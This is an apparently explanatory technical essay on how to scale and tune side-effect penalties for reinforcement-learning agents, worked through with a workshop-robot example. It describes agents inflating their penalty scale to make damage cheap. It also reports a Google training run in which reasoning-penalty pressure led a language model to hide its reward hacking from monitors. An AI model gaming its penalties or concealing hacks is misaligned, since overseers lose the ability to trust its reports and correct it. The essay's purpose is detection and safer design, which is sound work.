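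f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

It compresses gains and magnifies losses. A task value of 100 counts as only 4.6, while a safety value of −5 counts as −147. In the workshop, the shortcut's advantage of 0.15 would count as 0.14 and damage of 2 would count as −6.4, so the robot would avoid the shortcut.

To test how much units mattered, Smith and colleagues multiplied one objective at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100. In one gridworld, the agent carries bottles that break if it drops them. Rescaling the task reward hardly affected the transformed agent, whose average score during training stayed between 5.5 and 6.5. The score of an agent that added the two objectives fell from 6.0 to 1.4 as the task reward grew. Rescaling the safety objective affected the transformed agent much more. It scored 6.5 with the original units, 1.4 when the safety objective was multiplied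 by 0.01, and −3.5 when it was multiplied by 100. This fits the formula, which is nearly linear for tiny losses and rises very steeply for large ones.

The advantage disappeared in the bottle task when the agent transformed each reward instead of each Q-value. After training, the best transforms did about as well as an older method that gives safety priority.

### Replacing the price with a budget

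The designer can also fix the amount of side effects and let the price adjust, as in the constrained training of language models. The agent maximizes its task reward subject to a limit d on its average raw penalty, which safe reinforcement learning calls the cost. The training program adjusts λ after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(cost − d))

where K sets the speed of adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price. This price depends on the agent's conduct, but more damage makes it go up. Lindner and colleagues note that the two formulations are connected, since any fixed λ corresponds to some implied limit. A designer who states the limit directly can say what is tolerable without knowing what λ it takes to enforce it.

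Suppose the workshop's designer allows an average raw penalty of 0.1 per errand, which is one damaged lathe in 20 errands, with repairs in between. K is 0.01, and λ starts at zero and changes after every errand. At first the robot takes the shortcut each time, and each collision adds 0.01 × (2 − 0.1) = 0.019 to λ. After four collisions, λ is 0.076 and the shortcut is no longer worth taking. Each safe errand then lowers λ by 0.001 until the shortcut is worth taking again. After that, the robot hits the lathe about once in 20 errands, as the designer allowed. The penalty for a collision is no lower in the room with two lathes.

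The units of the task reward don't matter in the long run either, because λ keeps rising until it is high enough, but they do affect how long that takes. If the designer counts the task reward in cents, λ has to reach 7.5, and the robot hits the lathe 395 times before it stops.

#### Oscillation and overshoot

The rule adds up past excesses, so it reacts late and keeps penalizing old violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that engineers call this integral control, which tends to oscillate. When they trained simulated robots in Safety Gym to reach goals without touching hazards, the cost in most environments either oscillated around its limit or overshot it and took a long time to settle.

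Their remedy is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) that engineers use for thermostats and motors. It adds two terms to the running sum. One is proportional to the current excess, so the multiplier reacts at once. The other responds to increases in cost, so the multiplier can start rising before the agent reaches its limit. In four environments, adding the proportional term reduced total violations for every value of K below 0.1. Raising K alone also removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

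Researchers have since worked on smoother updates. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why λ jumps. If the agent's behavior is held constant, the objective is linear in λ, so the ideal response is to set λ to its maximum when the cost is over budget and to zero when it is under. Their smoother rule met the budget for average cost in all six settings they tested. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduced oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. PID and the simple rule are special cases of this method. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a PID multiplier for cars. But Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe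 Reinforcement Learning*, warn that results depend crucially on the multiplier and that there is limited evidence on how robust automatic updates are.

#### How a budget fails

A running sum can make the agent too cautious for a long time. Suppose the workshop robot needs 100 errands to discover the long way round, and hits the lathe on each. By then λ is 1.9, about 25 times the necessary 0.075, and it takes 1,825 safe errands to fall back to that level. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that the sum grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the agent starts out unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average of past excesses. This stops the buildup but can leave a permanent violation. With K still at 0.01 and no other term, λ could never exceed 0.019, which is too low to ever stop the robot from hitting the lathe.

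Capping λ involves a similar choice. With a cap of 0.05, the penalty for damaging the lathe would be at most 0.1, and the robot would ignore its budget. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) sets no cap. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets one for each environment by trying fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. The cap is the largest multiplier up to which the agent still earns more than 75% of its return without a penalty. The caps were 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others, so a multiplier that left the agent useful in one environment would have severely impaired its performance in another. During adaptation, λ peaked on average at a quarter to a half of its cap, usually within three episodes, then slowly declined.

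A multiplier that falls to zero creates a different risk. If the robot has had no reason to cause damage for a long time, damage carries no penalty. If somebody then offers it a small reward for wrecking the lathe, it wrecks the lathe, and the multiplier rises only afterwards. A minimum multiplier above zero would prevent this for small rewards.

The limit also applies only to the average penalty per errand. Destroying the lathe completely has a raw penalty of 10, so an agent that does this once in 100 errands meets the same limit as one that has a minor collision once in every 20. The limit does not hold during training either. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the agent's behavior, which can mean many violations before λ takes full effect.

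Some refinements bring back a scale that the agent influences. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost's gradient (the direction in which training would change the agent to alter its cost) by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so the two objectives influence training equally at λ = 1. In one environment, multiplying rewards by 10 or 0.1 left training almost unchanged with the ratio but changed it dramatically without it. But both gradients depend on the agent's current behavior. If the agent's choices barely affect the cost, the cost gradient is mostly noise, and the ratio scales that noise to the length of the reward gradient. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for every state. The penalty for the same damage can then differ between rooms again, although a room's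 multiplier rises because of violations there.

### Putting safety first

Under a strict priority, the agent first keeps its side effects as small as possible, then uses the task reward to choose among the actions that tie. The penalty therefore needs no scale, and no task reward, however large, can justify more damage.

Applied literally to AUP, this would make the robot do nothing almost every time, because the no-op always has a raw penalty of zero and nearly every other action changes some attainable utility slightly. In practice, the designer sets a threshold and treats all actions below it as equally safe. With a threshold of 0.5, the workshop robot may move around and cause a brief power dip, but it may not damage a lathe (a raw penalty of 2), even if the shortcut is worth a thousand times more than the long way round. It also may not do any other task that requires an action with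 a raw penalty above 0.5.

Smith and colleagues used an agent of this kind for comparison. It first brings its safety objective up to a threshold, then maximizes its task reward. In one of their gridworlds, the quickest route to the goal involves pushing a box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. The table gives average scores during training after they rescaled one objective. A score near 11 means the agent usually kept the box out of the corner, and a score near −15 means it usually didn't.

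| What changed | Plain sum | Log-exponential transform | Priority with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.8 |
| Task reward × 0.01 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| Task reward × 0.1 | −15.0 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| Task reward × 100 | −15.0 | −11.0 | 10.8 |
| Safety objective × 0.1 | −15.0 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| Safety objective × 10 | −15.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Safety objective × 100 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 10.5 |

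Priority made the units of the task reward irrelevant, which neither of the other methods achieved. The units of the safety objective still mattered, because the threshold is set in those units. When every violation looked ten times smaller, the damage fell within the threshold and the agent stopped avoiding it. In the workshop, a designer who switched to percentages without changing the threshold would have the opposite problem, because the harmless power dip would have a raw penalty of 50 and the robot would stand still.

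Dividing the raw penalty by a level scale before applying the threshold would remove the problem with percentages but let the agent change the limit. A 15% threshold would forbid damaging a lathe in the first room, where it is a 20% loss, and allow it in the second, where it is a 10% loss. The penalty for a mild action, measured once, would be a better unit.

A threshold on each step also gives the agent a reason to spread damage over several steps. Five steps with a raw penalty of 0.4 each stay under a threshold of 0.5 but add up to the same damage as one collision. A limit on the total would prevent this, but it would be a strictly enforced budget instead of a penalty weighed against reward.

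The threshold also makes learning harder, because the agent gets no signal from changes on the safe side of it. In the bottle task, the priority agent scored 1.8 during training, compared with 6.5 for the log-exponential transform. Smith and colleagues attributed the difference to the transform's smoothness. When they rounded its safety values to the nearest 100, so that the values changed in jumps as they do at a threshold, its score fell to 1.4.

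### Comparing the options

The designer can combine these options. A budget of 0.2 power dips per errand, with the dip measured once, gives the workshop robot the same limit as before, but the limit no longer depends on how the designer records lathe speed. The multiplier also adapts to the units of the task reward. The designer still has to remeasure the dip when people change the workshop, set a minimum multiplier, and add a separate rule against rare, very large losses.

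None of the options fixes the raw penalty. If the robot can build a helper whose actions don't register as side effects, those actions still won't register under a safer scale.

| Option | Independence from units | Comparability across environments | Independence from conduct | Behavior near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scale | No | Partial: one λ helped in four SafeLife tasks but failed with more auxiliary rewards | Yes | No division, so no spikes |
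| Mild action, measured once | Yes for auxiliary rewards; λ must still match the task reward | Good at first, worse as the environment changes | Yes, unless the agent can influence a new measurement | A tiny measurement makes every penalty too strong, but the designer can see it in advance |
| Level scale with a floor | No: added constants matter, and the floor has units | Partial | No: the price can still fall | Price never exceeds λ/d₀ |
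| Difference of logarithms | Multipliers cancel, added constants don't | Good for proportional losses | No: having more still makes damage cheaper | Infinite penalty for losing everything |
| Budget with a learned multiplier | The limit has units; the multiplier adapts to the task reward | The multiplier adapts, but the designer must reset the limit | No, but violations raise the price | No division; the price can fall to zero |
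| Priority with a threshold | Yes for the task reward, no for the penalty | The designer must reset the threshold | Yes, if the threshold is fixed in raw units | No division; small errors matter only close to the threshold |

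## Setting the strength and testing whether the agent moves the scale

A side-effect penalty needs a coefficient λ to set its strength, whatever its scale. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that lowering λ step by step could take an agent straight from doing nothing to acting dangerously. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2020) proved that this can't happen under a certain condition.

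### A safe range for λ

In the theorem, an agent picks the plan with the highest value of u − λI, where u is the plan's utility and I is its total impact before multiplication by λ. For a reinforcement learning agent, Turner takes u to be the discounted return and I to be the discounted total of the penalties. If the penalty has a scale, I is therefore a total of P/D. Utility must lie between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no impact. The designer needs four estimates:

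- I_c, the smallest impact that any catastrophic plan could have
- I_a, the largest impact of any acceptable plan
- u_high and u_low, the utilities of the best and worst acceptable plans

The agent becomes useful by the time λ falls to (u_high − u_low)/I_a. At that setting, the penalty takes at most u_high − u_low from the best acceptable plan. The plan is still worth at least u_low, and no plan too poor to be acceptable can beat that. While λ is above 1/I_c, the penalty for any catastrophe exceeds 1, so doing nothing is better. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives the width of the safe range:

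(I_c/I_a) × (u_high − u_low)

Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any acceptable plan, and acceptable plans are worth between 0.4 and 0.7. If I_a is 1, the safe range for λ runs from 0.3 down to 0.1, a factor of 3, so a designer who halves λ each time can't skip it. From 0.8, for example, λ goes to 0.4 and then to 0.2, where the best acceptable plan is worth at least 0.5 after the penalty and a catastrophe at most −1. Turner also proved a sharper version, which compares catastrophes with the worst acceptable plan instead of with doing nothing. It lowers the bottom of the range to 0.067, which widens the range to a factor of 4.5.

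A reader objected that a plan might have an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1,000. Turner answered that utility is bounded. For a reinforcement learning agent, the bound has to apply to the whole return, not just to the reward on each step.

The theorem gives the width of the range but not its location, so a designer who starts at λ = 1 may already be below the range. Turner suggests starting with λ equal to one over the impact of making a paperclip. Since no plan has a utility above 1, the agent then rejects any plan with a larger impact than making a paperclip. The designer must stop lowering λ once the agent is useful, because at a low enough λ the agent picks the plan with the highest utility.

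I_c is the hardest quantity to estimate, since nobody can list every catastrophe and measure the smallest. Turner accepts that reasoning about the ratio will remain informal but thinks the ratio is at least the right thing to reason about.

### How a growing scale uses up the margin

Suppose a designer sets λ = 0.2 in the example above, and the agent's scale later grows fourfold. A catastrophe that had an impact of 10 now has an impact of 2.5. On a later task with no acceptable plan, the agent may have to choose between doing nothing and causing a catastrophe worth 1 before the penalty. At the original scale, the penalty would have reduced that value to 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent would have done nothing. At the new scale, the penalty reduces it only to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent causes the catastrophe.

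The table shows how growth in D after the designer sets λ uses up a tenfold margin. The last column is the width of the safe range divided by the growth in D.

| Growth in D | Impact of the smallest catastrophe, if I_a was 1 | Width left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| Twofold | 5 | 1.5 |
| Fourfold | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Tenfold | 1 | 0.3 |

If we consider only impact, fourfold growth leaves a margin of 2.5 and tenfold growth leaves none. But the guarantee already disappears at threefold growth, because the acceptable plans differ in utility by only 0.3. If the width is below 1, even a designer who stopped at the highest useful λ has no guarantee.

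This suggests an acceptance criterion for a scale. Let K be the largest factor by which D could grow after the designer sets λ, and let s be the factor by which the designer lowers λ at each step. The last step may overshoot the top of the safe range by almost s, and growth may then weaken the penalty by K. The designer should accept the scale only if

(I_c/I_a) × (u_high − u_low) / K ≥ s

With halving and the same utilities, a scale measured once (K = 1) requires catastrophes to have at least 6.7 times the impact of acceptable plans. The required ratio rises to 13.3 if the scale can double and 26.7 if it can quadruple. A level scale without a ceiling fails unless the designer can limit the agent's growth in some other way.

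The criterion is sometimes too strict because it ignores the penalty for enlarging the scale. Under a level scale, an agent that grows fourfold in small steps adds about 1.4 to the impact of its plan, so a catastrophe that follows has a total impact of 3.9 instead of 2.5. The same growth would reduce the impact of an acceptable plan from 1 to 0.25, which is less than the 1.4 it adds, so an agent would accept the penalty only if it planned something more harmful. But the designer can't rely on that penalty, because an opportunity that stays open raises the scale before the agent takes it.

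### Tracing the path from action to reward

K is easier to bound if the agent has no reason to raise the scale. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check this with a diagram whose nodes are the agent's decision, its utility and the variables between them, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision could change its expected utility through that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision through the variable to the utility.

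For a live AUP scale, the path is

action → next state → scale → penalty → reward

If the agent recomputes a level, gap or reference-action scale in each state, there is a path from its action to the scale. No arrow leads from the action to a fixed divisor, so an agent cannot have an incentive to control it.

A path only makes an incentive possible, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't show how strong it is. The designer can measure its strength by computing the return twice, once normally and once with the scale held at the value it would have had without the action. Suppose the workshop robot, which causes a raw penalty of 2 on every step, is again offered a second lathe. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, accepting adds a penalty of 1 and reduces later penalties by a discounted total of 0.9. Holding the scale at 10 removes that reduction, so 0.9 is the part of the return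 that comes from the change in scale.

If the lathe also brought in 0.2 of primary reward, the robot would gain 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1 by accepting it. With the scale held fixed, the robot would lose 0.8.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to remove such an incentive without changing the environment. The agent trains only on the part of an action's effect that doesn't pass through a chosen variable. Training replaces that variable's real value with the value it would have had under a trusted default policy, a forecast of how it would change naturally, or its current value. The paper classifies current-reward-function optimization, in which an agent judges future states by the reward function it has now, as a case of using the current value. The equivalent for a side-effect penalty is to scale the penalty for all future side effects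 by today's D.

Their first experiment also shows a limit of this approach. An agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. If training holds the person's position fixed, the agent takes the long path. But if the agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. A robot that sets side-effect penalties using the current value of D would behave similarly. It wouldn't accept a second lathe to lower its penalties, but once somebody had installed one, it would apply the lower penalty to the next damage it did.

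In a second experiment, on content recommendation, removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the change but didn't stop it. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their tastes. A live scale is likely to drift without an incentive too, because useful agents acquire tools and resources as part of their work, so a designer who removes the incentive still needs to bound K.

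### Why blocking the gradient isn't enough

Having the training software treat D as a constant when it computes gradients, as GRPO's code does with σ, is only a partial fix. It prevents small changes to the policy's parameters from improving the objective by changing D inside the formula. The agent can still improve the objective by changing D through its effects on the environment.

In a basic policy-gradient method, the software multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by the return that followed the action. It doesn't differentiate the return, so blocking the gradient through D changes nothing. At λ = 1, the shortcut is still worth taking only in the room with two lathes. Each errand there earns 0.05 more than the best errand in the first room, so training makes the actions that led the robot there more likely if the gain exceeds the loss from making the trip.

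Blocking gradients through D can reduce the incentive to increase D for an agent that learns by differentiating through a world model. But if the agent also has a network that predicts later returns, that network learns to assign higher value to states with a large D, which restores the incentive. A blocked D also fails Farquhar and colleagues' requirement that the substituted value not depend on the action "even indirectly", because it still depends on the state that the action led to.

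### Four checks

The easiest check is to log P and D separately. The invented log below follows the workshop robot through training with a level scale. The workshop's owner repairs the lathes between errands.

| Errands so far | Raw penalty per errand | Scale | Scaled penalty | Lathes damaged per 100 errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.040 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.031 | 25 |
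| 3,000 | 0.60 | 24 | 0.025 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.020 | 40 |

A designer who plotted only the scaled penalty would conclude that the robot had become twice as careful. In fact, it damages lathes twice as often, and the scale has grown fourfold. At the original scale of 10, the last scaled penalty would have been 0.08. K is now at least 4, so a tenfold margin no longer meets the criterion. (In a real log, D varies within each batch, so the average of P/D can differ from the average P divided by the average D. The designer should record all three.)

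The designer can't tell from the log alone why the scale grew. A second robot can be trained from the same starting point with the scale frozen at 10, while the designer keeps recording D, the value the live scale would have had. This robot gains nothing from a larger D. If D still reaches 40, the growth is a by-product of the task, and the designer needs a fixed scale or a ceiling. If D stays near 10, the live scale caused the growth, perhaps by giving the robot a reason to enlarge it, or perhaps only because weaker penalties made the robot more active. To separate these explanations, the designer can train a third robot whose penalties use the first robot's recorded scale as a fixed timetable. The penalty for a given side effect then falls just as fast, but the third robot can't influence the scale. If its D grows less than the first robot's, the incentive contributed to the growth. The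 designer should repeat each run with several random seeds, since two runs can differ by chance.

Next, the designer can change D by hand while leaving the workshop as it is. Doubling D everywhere has the same effect as halving λ, and shows how much less cautious the robot would become. Doubling it in only one room tests whether the robot seeks out places where the penalty is lower. A policy that doesn't receive D as an input won't react immediately, so training has to continue for a while. If the robot then moves its errands to that room, the lower penalty must be the reason, because nothing else about the room has changed.

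The last check measures side effects with something outside the fraction, such as the number of damaged lathes or SafeLife's hidden score. This also catches faults in the raw penalty, such as failing to count damage done by a helper. The outside measure should stay out of the reward, or training will optimize it too.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalized measure improved but the behavior didn't. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the language model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, terms related to reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading) became 61% less frequent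 in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so if the number of hacks rose in proportion to those signs, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. Anyone who tracked only the mentions would have made the same mistake as a designer who plotted only the scaled penalty, although this case didn't involve a scale. Google found the problem by examining the solutions.

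### Ideal planners and trained agents

The theorem and the diagrams both describe agents that choose the best available plan. Turner came to think that treating a reward function as an agent's goal seriously misunderstands trained systems. On this view, reward acts more like a learning rate for each piece of experience, because it determines how strongly that experience changes the policy. A policy trained with a side-effect penalty needn't aim to keep the penalty low, or represent it at all.

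*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which depends on whether optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. A diagram can therefore show that an agent would benefit from enlarging the scale without showing that a particular agent is trying to do so.

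An ideal planner that knew the formula would enlarge its scale the first time doing so increased its return. A learner first has to reach a larger scale during training and receive the lower penalties often enough to change its policy. A scale can therefore pass every check in an environment where the agent has no chance to enlarge it, as was mostly the case in AUP's gridworlds, and fail later. The test environment should include such chances, such as a supplier who regularly offers the robot another lathe.

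A learner can also acquire the habit without aiming to affect the scale. If errands in the room with two lathes get more reward, training strengthens whatever in the network led the robot there, which could be a general tendency to collect equipment. A planner would stop as soon as the behavior no longer increased its reward, but a trained habit can outlast the penalty that produced it. So it is safer to freeze the scale before training than after.

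Lowering λ is also less informative with a learner. An ideal planner switches to a catastrophic plan as soon as λ makes that plan the best. A learner that causes no catastrophe at a low λ may just not have found a catastrophic plan yet, and could find one with more training or a more capable model. It can also cause a catastrophe by mistake at a λ that is safe according to the theorem.

Turner's later view weakens the prediction that an agent will enlarge its scale, but makes it more important to measure during training whether it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. A designer could treat moving to states with a larger scale as the trait, and estimate how much the lower penalties in those states contributed to its increase.
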